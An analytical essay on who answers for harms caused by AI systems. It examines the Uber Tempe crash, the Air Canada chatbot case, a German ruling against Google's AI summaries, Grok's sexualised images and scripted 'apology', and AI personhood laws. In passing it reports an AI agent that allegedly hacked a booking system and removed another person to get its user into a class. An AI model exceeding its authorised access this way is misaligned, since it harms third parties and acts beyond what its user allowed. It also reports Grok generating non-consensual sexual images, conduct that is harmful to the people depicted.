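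This depends on a particular view of punishment. Courts fine companies, which feel nothing, and anyone who thinks the purpose of punishment is to change behaviour can count a fine as punishment. However, fines work on companies because the people who run and own them care about money, and a car's software has nobody in that position. Sparrow also accepts that a merely unpredictable weapon resembles long-range artillery, where whoever orders the fire accepts that some shells will land off target. Uber's car was closer to the artillery than to the aircraft in his example, since it did not target Herzberg for any reason.

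John Danaher writes about more ordinary machines. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), he treats compensation as an easier problem than retribution, because the law can make a company pay without proof of fault, or set up an insurance fund. Retribution requires someone who deserves to suffer for a wrong, and Danaher thinks a person deserves that only if they were at least grossly negligent. He cites psychological studies suggesting that people naturally look for a culprit when someone is hurt and want a punishment that fits the culprit's guilt. He expects this desire to go unsatisfied more often as machines cause more of the harm, and calls the result a retribution gap.

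A strict retributivist can object that if nobody deserves punishment, no guilty person has escaped it, so nothing is missing. Danaher accepts this, but he worries that people whose desire to punish goes unsatisfied may turn on a scapegoat or lose respect for courts that punish no one. Herzberg's family received a settlement before any verdict, and Vasquez was the only person to receive a criminal sentence.

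### Four gaps, tested on the Tempe crash

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias's gap is several gaps, because "responsibility" covers different things that can fail separately. They add that bureaucracies and companies created such gaps long before machine learning.

A culpability gap exists when people cause avoidable harm but each has a legitimate excuse. There was little such gap in the Tempe case, because Vasquez knew the rule against phones, and Uber knew that pedestrians crossed mid-block and that some of its drivers had broken the rule. Naming a guilty individual inside the company is much harder. Switching off Volvo's automatic braking, delaying emergency braking and cutting the crew each had a plausible reason on its own, and the danger came from the combination. Political theorists call this the problem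 of many hands. It may help to explain why no manager faced charges, though Polk's letter doesn't mention it.

Moral accountability, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term, is the duty to explain one's actions to others, which is close to answerability. AI threatens it when people can't make sense of what the system they are using does. Their example is a doctor who cannot explain a computer-aided diagnosis to a patient. Vasquez faced this gap during the drive because she had no indication that the system kept relabelling an object ahead or had suspended braking. The gap largely closed after the crash, when Uber replayed the sensor data for investigators and could explain why it had adopted each rule.

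Public accountability, the duty of officials to explain their decisions to the public, was almost entirely missing before the crash. Arizona allowed testing under a governor's order that required no application, and no official had assessed Uber's safety plans, so there was no assessment to defend. Opaque algorithms did not cause this lack of accountability. Polk's unexplained decision made it worse, while the NTSB's long public report did much to reduce it. But the NTSB can only make recommendations, and when it published the report, twenty months after the death, Arizona still had no process for approving tests.

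The widest gap was in active responsibility, which is forward-looking and concerns whether people recognise their duties to prevent harm and are able and motivated to carry them out. It largely overlaps with role responsibility. Uber's test division had no formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager. Vasquez knew her duty, but it was one that people generally perform badly. The NTSB cites research showing that humans are poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer.

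Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend "meaningful human control", their term for designing the whole system of people and machines around human reasons and abilities. Uber moved in this direction when it resumed testing in December 2018. Each car now carried two people, a chime sounded if the driver looked away for several seconds, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber had solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars.

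### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement that protects the technology by blaming the nearest human when an automated system fails, even if that person barely controlled it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and suddenly left confused pilots to fly the plane.

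Vasquez fits this description only in part. The brake and steering wheel worked, and she could have used them at any moment. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, discusses whether it is reasonable to expect a backup driver to respond instantly in such a situation. On the NTSB's figures, an attentive driver would have had a few seconds to react, so Vasquez did not need extreme reflexes. It is easier to criticise Uber for relying on her to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, on a route she had completed 73 times in autonomous mode, while hardly ever checking that she did. Vasquez can deserve blame for her lapse and still have taken some of the blame that Uber deserved.

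### Replies to the gap argument

Many people would say that whoever puts a risky machine to use accepts the consequences in advance. This argument applies well to Uber, which knew its system was unfinished and tested it on a public road anyway. But accepting a risk isn't always wrong. A hospital that introduces a well-tested surgical robot knows it will occasionally fail. If the hospital took every sensible precaution, it may owe a family compensation without deserving blame. The argument also leaves open who accepted the risk. Vasquez switched the system on herself, but she had not designed the test.

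Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that some failures will be no one's fault. Bridges occasionally collapse although nobody was careless, and people tolerate this if engineers have made the risk as low as they feasibly can and no one bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes an agreed standard of care. Engineers have one for bridges, but what counts as reasonable care with AI is still disputed. Uber would fail almost any standard, since it had switched off automatic braking that would probably have prevented the crash.

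Danaher discusses a stricter rule, under which senior managers would answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. Announcing the rule in advance would encourage caution and make it fairer to punish managers under it. However, he points to Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general executed after the Second World War for atrocities his troops committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and Yamashita was allegedly unaware of the atrocities. If the rule always makes someone punishable, that person will sometimes have done nothing wrong.

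People can also take responsibility for harm that was not their fault. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to console him, but would think less of him if he shrugged it off. Similarly, an executive who went to a victim's family, explained what had happened and promised changes would be acting well even if she was blameless. But this depends on goodwill, and a company's lawyers may advise against anything that sounds like an admission. It also doesn't justify punishment, because volunteering to take responsibility doesn't make a blameless person deserve to be punished.

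In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that no gap exists because moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. Practices of blame do adapt, but a community may still hold the wrong person responsible. In Tempe, prosecutors charged only the employee behind the wheel. If the practice can stretch to include the car, holding the car responsible seems to mean little more than correcting its software. Floridi and Sanders already used "accountable" in this limited sense, which leaves a bereaved family with no one to confront.

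Others suspect that talk of a gap mainly benefits companies, which can say that nobody could have predicted what their product did. Véliz and Johnson have related worries about treating machines as agents, and Danaher warns that manufacturers might make robots look human so that people blame the robots. These concerns are a good reason to check any claim that a harm was unforeseeable against the company's own records. But they do not refute Matthias, because the gap could exist even if talk of it benefits companies.

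Danaher has since argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that some gaps are welcome. When every option is bad, as when doctors must decide which patient gets the last ventilator, handing the choice to a machine may spare people a heavy burden. The benefit is doubtful if someone still has to choose how the machine ranks the patients. The choice in Tempe was not tragic in this sense, since braking for Herzberg would have required almost no sacrifice.

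### Traffic law without a driver

Lawmakers have since tried to settle in advance who answers for a driverless car. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", takes responsibility for how the car drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for offences such as dangerous driving, but must take over when the car gives a proper warning. Regulators can fine the company, and the company commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies important safety information. In 2025 the government said it expected to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

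The Act puts the duty on the party best able to improve the car, and nobody has to decide whether the car understood anything. But it probably would not have protected Vasquez, because the immunity covers authorised systems and hers was still a prototype. Safety drivers in test cars can still be blamed in the way Elish describes.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, for an illegal U-turn, but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, officers in the state have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company instead. The notice carries no fine of its own, but the company must report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend its permit. Repeated notices would give regulators a record of what a fleet keeps doing wrong, which is more useful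 for fixing software than a single penalty.

Investigators also handle crashes with no driver to examine. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, the NTSB opened an investigation with Waymo and the local police as parties. Parties contribute to the inquiry, and being one does not imply fault.

In a Florida case where the car did have a driver, a civil jury divided the fault between him and the manufacturer. In 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His car ran through a junction in Key Largo and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the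 fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was a third, about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Punitive damages are usually the closest civil law comes to retribution, so the award is some evidence against Danaher's view that the desire to punish will have no proper target. The evidence is limited because Autopilot required human supervision and the plaintiffs could point to Tesla's own decisions about its design and marketing. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

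## Whose words a chatbot speaks: Air Canada, Google and Grok

Unlike driving software, which does harm by moving a car, a chatbot usually does harm through words that somebody reads and believes. A person who wants compensation therefore first has to show whose words they were.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to another page, where the airline stated that it did not accept claims after the trip. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied for the refund within a week of booking. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada did not pay the refund.

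Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and won. According to the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it, whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page.

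Later accounts often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, as Schneier (2026) does in *AI and Liability*, but the words are Rivers's interpretation of a one-line argument. The airline's actual argument was weak on its own terms. "Servant" is the old legal word for an employee, and companies are routinely liable for what their employees tell customers, so Air Canada would probably have lost even if the chatbot had counted as an employee.

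Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim succeeds when a business carelessly gives false information to someone it owes a duty of care, and that person loses money by reasonably relying on it. He saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88, the difference between the fares, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

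Rivers did not need to ask what the chatbot knew or intended, because he found that the airline had been careless. But Air Canada offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked or how anyone had checked it, so the decision gives little guidance on how much checking is enough. A company with good testing records might win a similar case.

### Google's own statement

In January 2026 a Google search for the German publisher Verlagshaus24 together with the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, the summary Google's software writes above the ordinary results. The summary began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, including subscription traps and bills for phone calls that never took place. The software had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source it cited did not mention the publisher.

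The publisher and one of its subsidiaries, which the summary also named, sent Google a warning letter in February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, pointed them to an online form, and three weeks later asked for more information. The companies sought an injunction, and on 28 May Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court rejected two minor requests and made Google pay 80% of the court fees.

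The result depended on a distinction in German law between those who infringe someone's rights directly and those who only contribute. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that German courts had long put search engines in the second group. A search engine that merely lists other people's pages is liable only if it does nothing after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Google argued that its summaries also only passed on content from other websites.

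The court disagreed, mainly because the summary contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. It also noted that the software had reworded the material and arranged it under its own headings. Google had introduced the system and was the only party that could influence its algorithms, so the judges treated the text as Google's own statement.

Google also argued that users could follow the links and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared Google's AI summary to a newspaper headline. Under German press law, a publisher is responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article corrects it. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check it. Finally, Google argued that an automatic revision had already removed the text, but nothing prevented the system from producing it again.

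The judges also gave a reason that resembles Matthias's responsibility gap. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims, so the publishers might have no remedy against anyone if Google were liable only for obvious violations. By itself, this is a poor argument that Google made the claims, since a person can suffer a loss for which nobody is liable. It is a better reason not to extend an old exemption to a new product, which is how the court used it.

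Presumably nobody at Google held any belief about Verlagshaus24, so on the traditional definition nobody there lied. That didn't help Google, because German courts interpret a statement by what a reasonable reader would take it to mean, whatever the speaker intended. The missing belief even counted against Google where the claims were opinions, which German law protects more strongly than false statements of fact. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the judges gave this protection less weight because they saw the opinion as an algorithm's result and not as anyone's conviction. The court could consistently hold Google liable for the words and give them less protection as opinion. A firm that prints a rumour about a rival has to answer for it even if no employee believes it, and the lack of belief weakens any claim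 that the firm is defending its convictions.

The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. It grants a preliminary injunction but no damages, and the judges did not decide whether Google has to check such claims before anyone complains, because these publishers had complained. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that the company would appeal.

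A Berlin court took a different view on 1 June, when it rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results about imitation perfumes. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the judges thought users understand such a summary as a digest of other people's websites, for which the search engine only supplies the technical framework. That description fits an accurate summary, but it is harder to apply to the Munich one, because no website had made the claim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may soon address the wider question, because a court in Hamm has allowed an appeal to it in a related case. In Ontario, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over a summary that falsely called him a sex offender.

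### Grok's "apology"

In late December 2025 users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimate that Grok made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Some of the pictures showed children.

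Within days, news outlets reported that Grok had apologised. A post on its account said "I deeply regret an incident on Dec 28, 2025", described an image of two girls aged about 12 to 16, and added that xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues". Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked for this text and that xAI had not posted it. The company said nothing for days, then replied to the press with "Legacy Media Lies", according to CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors*.

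An apology needs someone who can answer for the act, accept that it was wrong and undertake to behave differently. The undertaking is worth little unless that person has some power to carry it out. Grok's post had the right form, since it used "I", named a wrong and mentioned a remedy. But writing it changed nothing in the model or its safeguards, and xAI would have to carry out the promised review. A second version from 2 January, quoted in The London Economic, begins "Meesa so sorry, community!" in the comic dialect of the *Star Wars* character Jar Jar Binks, which a contrite person would probably have refused to use.

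People also apologise in words that others gave them. A parent tells a child to say sorry, and a press officer drafts an executive's statement. The executive makes the statement her own by delivering it, and people can hold her to it afterwards. Likewise, if xAI had published Grok's text under its own name, the text would have been a real apology from the company, even though a machine had drafted it.

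Air Canada had to stand by what its chatbot wrote about refunds, but it doesn't follow that xAI apologised through Grok. A court can make a company bear the consequences of a statement it never meant, whereas an apology is worth having only because the wrongdoer accepts the fault. Someone who relied on the promised review might therefore have a complaint against xAI without having received an apology from it.

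Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* gives a blunter reason, that Grok "is not a human" and has no sense of what is happening. A functionalist would reject the first part as a reason, and the second is hard to test. Neither is needed, because even a chatbot that understood every word could not have bound xAI to a review that nobody at the company had agreed to.

The mistake had practical consequences. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted Grok as writing that "we" had found lapses in safeguards and were "urgently fixing them". A reader would naturally conclude that the company had admitted the fault and was fixing it. X announced restrictions only on 14 January. Nine reporters then tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times*. They found that Grok's public account had largely stopped producing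 such images, but that the chatbot itself still made them, even when the reporters warned it that the people shown did not consent.

Regulators addressed the companies. French officials reported the material to prosecutors as "manifestly illegal", and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, urgently contacted X. By 7 January, according to Semafor's *AI chatbot Grok under fire for sexual images* (2026), authorities in the EU, India and Malaysia were also looking into it. Musk warned users that anyone who generated illegal material would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. The users who typed the requests were at fault, but that does not excuse a company whose product carried out those requests in public.

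### Four ways to make a person answer for a machine

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The person who lost the place might want to sue.

One route is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. The user may have been careless in giving the agent so much freedom. The developer may also have been careless if its tests had shown agents attacking websites to complete errands and it did too little to prevent this. As in the Tempe crash, negligence depends on what people could foresee and what precautions were reasonable, and courts have few standards for judging this because AI agents are so new.

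Product liability does not require proof of carelessness. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) explains that commercial sellers are strictly liable for injuries from a product that is defective in its design, manufacture or accompanying information. The claimant still has to prove a defect, which is difficult when the product is a neural network. To address this, Herbosch (2025) proposes in *Liability for AI Agents* treating substandard training data as a manufacturing defect, like a bad batch of steel, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. However, product liability mainly covers bodily injury and property damage, so it would probably not help someone whose only loss was a missed fitness class.

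Vicarious liability, which makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs, is hard to apply to a machine that works for someone. The situation looks similar, but the employee must first have committed a wrong. When a courier drives carelessly, the court compares him with a reasonable driver, finds that he broke a duty he owed to other people, and makes his firm pay. An AI agent owes no legal duties, so it cannot commit a wrong of this kind. It is also unclear what a court should compare it with, since a careful human, an average AI agent and the best one on the market would set very different standards. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls this the "baseline problem" of artificial negligence.

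Agency law has a similar difficulty. In law, an agent agrees to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control and with a duty of loyalty. The principal is bound by the agent's authorised acts. A program cannot agree to anything in the legal sense or be sued for disloyalty. The idea of authority is also hard to apply. The Australian user authorised a booking but presumably not a hack. If a human assistant had done the same, the user could say that the assistant had exceeded his instructions, and the victim could sue the assistant. With an AI agent, the user may still be able to argue this, but the victim has no assistant to sue.

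Kolt (2026) argues that the usual ways of keeping human agents honest, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, might also fail with AI systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use agency law to list what can go wrong and then look to computer science for solutions. This seems sensible, since the threat of a lawsuit can't deter a program but a developer can build a spending limit into it.

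Schneier thinks the law should treat AI agents as the agents of whoever deploys them. If a company would be liable for a false summary by a human writer, it should be liable for the same summary by a machine, because otherwise businesses could escape liability by replacing their staff with machines. This is a strong argument, and courts could follow it without deciding that the machine did anything wrong, by asking whether the act would have been wrongful if an employee had done it. That test is straightforward for a careless error but harder to apply to fraud, which depends on what the employee knew, because the court would have to decide what counts as a program's knowledge.

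This approach also doesn't require making AI systems legal persons. The law firm Jones Walker describes a paper in which Gervais and Nay distinguish a thing's legal status from attribution, meaning how the law assigns intent and responsibility for what it does, and argue that attribution "can operate without status". Courts already seem to be moving this way. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that a US court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Workday faced the liability, and as a company it can owe duties and pay damages.

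### California's ban on one excuse

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. Under AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in its defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

A 2025 letter from the University of San Diego supporting the bill compared the excuse to blaming the dog in a dog-bite case, and noted that AI has no liability insurance or bank account. Business groups objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how a system behaved. The law as enacted lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else was partly at fault.

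Because of these exceptions, the law has a narrow effect. A developer can no longer argue that the AI acted by itself, but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did, which will sound more plausible the more independently the system acts. That argument depends on evidence, though, and the developer's own test results may refute it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledged that no defendant was known to have won with the defence the bill abolished, so the law is best understood as a precaution. It only stops the people behind AI systems from using the systems' autonomy as an excuse, without denying that the systems are autonomous in the engineers' sense.

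### Two European directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people prove that someone was at fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. Victims can rarely prove that link from outside the company. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

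The EU did revise its Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. The revised directive defines software, including AI, as a product, however it is delivered. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if the claimant doesn't prove carelessness. If the technology is so complex that a defect would be excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that one is likely. The court must then presume the product is defective unless the manufacturer rebuts that presumption. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release, the feature that worried Matthias most.

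The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data files. It would cover a crash like the one in Tempe, but it would do little for those harmed in the three chatbot cases. Moffatt lost only money, and the publishers are companies, which cannot claim under it. A woman whom Grok showed undressed could claim only if the images had caused her medically recognised harm. Those who could not claim would have to rely on each country's ordinary law of fault, and the abandoned directive might have helped some of them do so.

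### What the maker of a model owes

None of the three cases settles what a company owes if it only supplies the model. Air Canada put its chatbot in front of customers, and Moffatt did not sue whoever had built it. Google and xAI each built their own systems and offered them to the public. With many AI agents now, one company trains the model, another builds an agent on it and a third gives the agent access to its customers' accounts. After an accident, the developer can say that the third company chose the permissions, and the third company can say that it had no way to inspect the training.

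AB 316 prevents all of them from blaming the machine, but it doesn't specify how to divide the loss among them. Srinivasan (2026) suggests that legislators could make each developer liable for the whole loss, split it by fault, or presume that the main responsibility lies with the developer of the agent that coordinated the others. The companies can also agree on a division by contract, but lawyers cited by PYMNTS point out that such contracts do not bind consumers or regulators.

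It is also unclear which developers product liability covers. The EU's directive covers makers of defective components, which can include a model inside someone else's product, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release and a company's internal use of its own model among the situations that limit the scope of product liability in the United States. Internal use matters because a developer may run its most capable systems for months before selling them, and a system could harm someone outside the company during that time.

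Rossini (2026) concluded in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* on 2 December that essential gaps remain, especially for the developers of models. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House nevertheless prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe. It adds that experts doubt US law covers what Stanciuc calls rogue agents, and that members of Congress are drafting bills. If lawsuits take the place of new rules, the first people these agents harm will have to pay lawyers to find out what a developer owes them.

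## Proposals to make AI systems legal persons, as companies are

Nobody can sue a program, but lawmakers could change that. In its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (16 February 2017), the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a new legal status for robots. It suggested that in the long run "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". They would then have legal personhood, meaning that they could hold rights or duties in law, as companies do.

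The European Parliament was cautious about making robots electronic persons. It listed the idea last of six options for the Commission to study, and the other five concerned insurance and compensation funds. It also said that for the time being a human must be responsible, and that a trainer's responsibility should increase with the time spent training the robot. Like Matthias, it worried that existing rules might not identify anyone who must pay when a robot makes its own decisions. Compulsory insurance would solve much of that problem without a new legal status, because an insurer can pay a victim whether or not the robot is a legal person.

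In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to legal personhood for robots in an open letter to the European Commission. They thought the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that a legal status modelled on that of human beings would give robots human rights, and that one modelled on that of companies assumes that people represent and direct the legal person. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey's complaint that manufacturers wanted the status to escape responsibility for their machines.

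The European Commission never proposed legal personhood for AI systems. In 2019 its expert group advised that the law could attribute any harm to existing persons, and in October 2020 the European Parliament itself declared that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU extended product liability to software instead.

### American laws against AI personhood

In the United States, state legislators have been moving to deny AI systems legal personhood, though no state had granted it. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which counts at least nine states with such laws or bills. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported that by 20 April the Oklahoma bill had also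 cleared a committee and Tennessee's legislature had passed its own bill.

Ohio legislators are considering a bill that would deny AI systems personhood and bar them from being spouses, managers or property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. The bill will probably lapse, since Trau (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, that the state was unlikely to pass AI rules before its December deadline. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing a law under which nobody could treat AI as a person or use it to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

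Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, called AI a man-made tool and said "it should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Companies are also man-made, but they have many rights. The bill avoids this difficulty by exempting them. It denies personhood to AI systems, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, but does not change the status of companies and municipalities, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

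Maynard also gave a practical reason in Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, which is that a company running self-driving cars might blame the technology for a crash. His bill would do less about this than he hopes. It would stop the company from telling a victim to sue the car, which victims already cannot do, but the company could still argue that no one could have foreseen the crash. California's ban on the autonomy defence addresses the excuse more directly, and Camuel's proposal might do the same in criminal cases.

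*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the *California Law Review*, gives a different reason for the bans in Idaho and Utah. Legislators there used genetics as the test for personhood, an idea they borrowed from laws that treat embryos as persons. That test would exclude every company, so these states cannot be applying it to all legal persons.

The Regulatory Review calls the bans on AI personhood premature and says they settle the question permanently while research on AI cognition continues. That overstates their force, because a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. The criticism is fairer when legislators also declare that AI systems cannot be conscious or have moral status, because they can decide who may own property but have no power over whether a system feels anything.

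### Legal persons without minds

A company is a legal person because the law lets it own things, make contracts, sue and owe damages, whether or not anyone believes it has a mind. *Tool or Colleague?* quotes the legal scholar Christopher Stone as writing that the lawyer's world "is peopled with inanimate right-holders", including trusts, nation-states and ships. Dai traces the practice back to Roman law and argues that legal personhood has historically served the needs of governance rather than being a mark of moral agency.

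Legal personhood can also be granted in parts. A court can arrest a ship to satisfy a claim against it, but the ship cannot vote or marry. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately as needed. For example, a legislature might create an "individual" that people can make contracts with and sanction for breaking them, without deciding whether the AI system behind it is conscious.

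List would give AI systems legal personhood and what he calls derivative rights only if doing so served those who matter for their own sake, such as human beings and perhaps animals. A university's rights to own buildings and employ staff are derivative, because it has them to help it teach and not because the university matters for its own sake. In 2021 List suspected that granting AI systems this status would not meet his test, but he thought the answer could change as the systems became more autonomous. Leo XIV's objection that personhood for machines could leave injured people with no human to confront is relevant to this test, because it is about people being made worse off.

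### Whether a company can deserve blame

Some philosophers go further and argue that certain companies are themselves to blame for what they do. In 1979 Peter French argued that a company has an internal decision structure, made up of its positions and its rules for what counts as a company decision. He thought that when people act within that structure, they produce something the company intended, which may differ from what any of them wanted.

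A frequent example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, but the later prosecutions failed. If only individuals can be responsible, much of the blame for the disaster seems to belong to no one.

List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, warns against concluding that a company must be responsible for a harm because no individual was. Suppose an unforeseeable mix of crowds in a town centre causes a stampede, though no pedestrian, police officer or official did anything wrong. Nobody is responsible, and it would be silly to blame the crowd just so that somebody is held responsible. The same warning applies to machines, since the absence of human fault is no evidence that the machine is at fault.

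List and Pettit's test, which Dai applied to language models, is whether a company itself can judge its choices right or wrong and act on that judgement, has the information to do so, and controls what it does.

List thinks well-organised companies can meet all three. They have compliance departments and ethics committees, and outsiders can challenge a company's policy with reasons and get a reasoned answer. Pettit calls an agent of this kind "conversable".

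List and Pettit's work on voting is meant to refute the objection that a company's judgements are only its members' judgements added together. For example, a ferry company might let a ship sail only if the crew is large enough, the doors are reliable and the weather is safe. Its three directors vote on each point, and the company then applies its rule to the results.

| | Crew large enough? | Doors reliable? | Weather safe? | Should the ship sail? |
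|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each director doubts one point and therefore thinks the ship should stay in port. But each point passes by two votes to one, so the company concludes that the ship should sail, which none of its directors believes. If the directors also voted directly on sailing, the company would accept all three points but reject what follows from them, and could not coherently defend its decision. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. When questions are logically connected in this way, no procedure can guarantee consistent answers if it settles each question only by the members' views on that question and treats all members and all questions alike.

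The example shows that a company's judgement can differ from every member's judgement, but not that the company deserves blame if the ship sinks. The directors adopted the rule, saw the result and could have kept the ship in port, so they deserve plenty of blame. A spreadsheet could apply the same rule and give the same result, and nobody would blame it. The case for blaming the company therefore depends on whether it can respond to moral criticism, which a spreadsheet cannot do.

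### List's extension to AI

List argues that if companies can qualify, AI systems can too, at least in principle. He thinks agency can run on different kinds of hardware: biological in people and animals, electronic in computers, and social in companies, which he describes as AI systems. If a network of committees can make moral judgements and act on them, then being electronic does not by itself rule out an AI system.

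List also rejects the reply that a machine's acts are always its makers' acts. He notes that parents shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The comparison is too generous to developers, who can retrain their product, restrict what it may do or withdraw it from sale, powers that parents lack over a grown child. List still holds that people share responsibility for what an AI system does if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it, and that making the system a legal person would not remove that responsibility. Directors can likewise be personally responsible even though their company is a legal person.

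List did not think the systems of 2021 came close to meeting his conditions. For settings where mistakes can do serious harm, such as medicine and war, he proposed that regulators permit an autonomous system only if it was fit to be held responsible, or if legal representatives took full responsibility for it. Assets or insurance would have to back the arrangement, so that no one could use "the algorithm did it" as an excuse.

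*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring AI to be "moral" is too demanding, because the requirement is technically difficult to meet and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability to a group can fill a responsibility gap only if there is already an independent reason to hold that group responsible. This second point matters more for blame than for compensation, since a hospital can agree to pay for its diagnostic system's errors without becoming guilty of them.

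### What companies have and AI systems may lack

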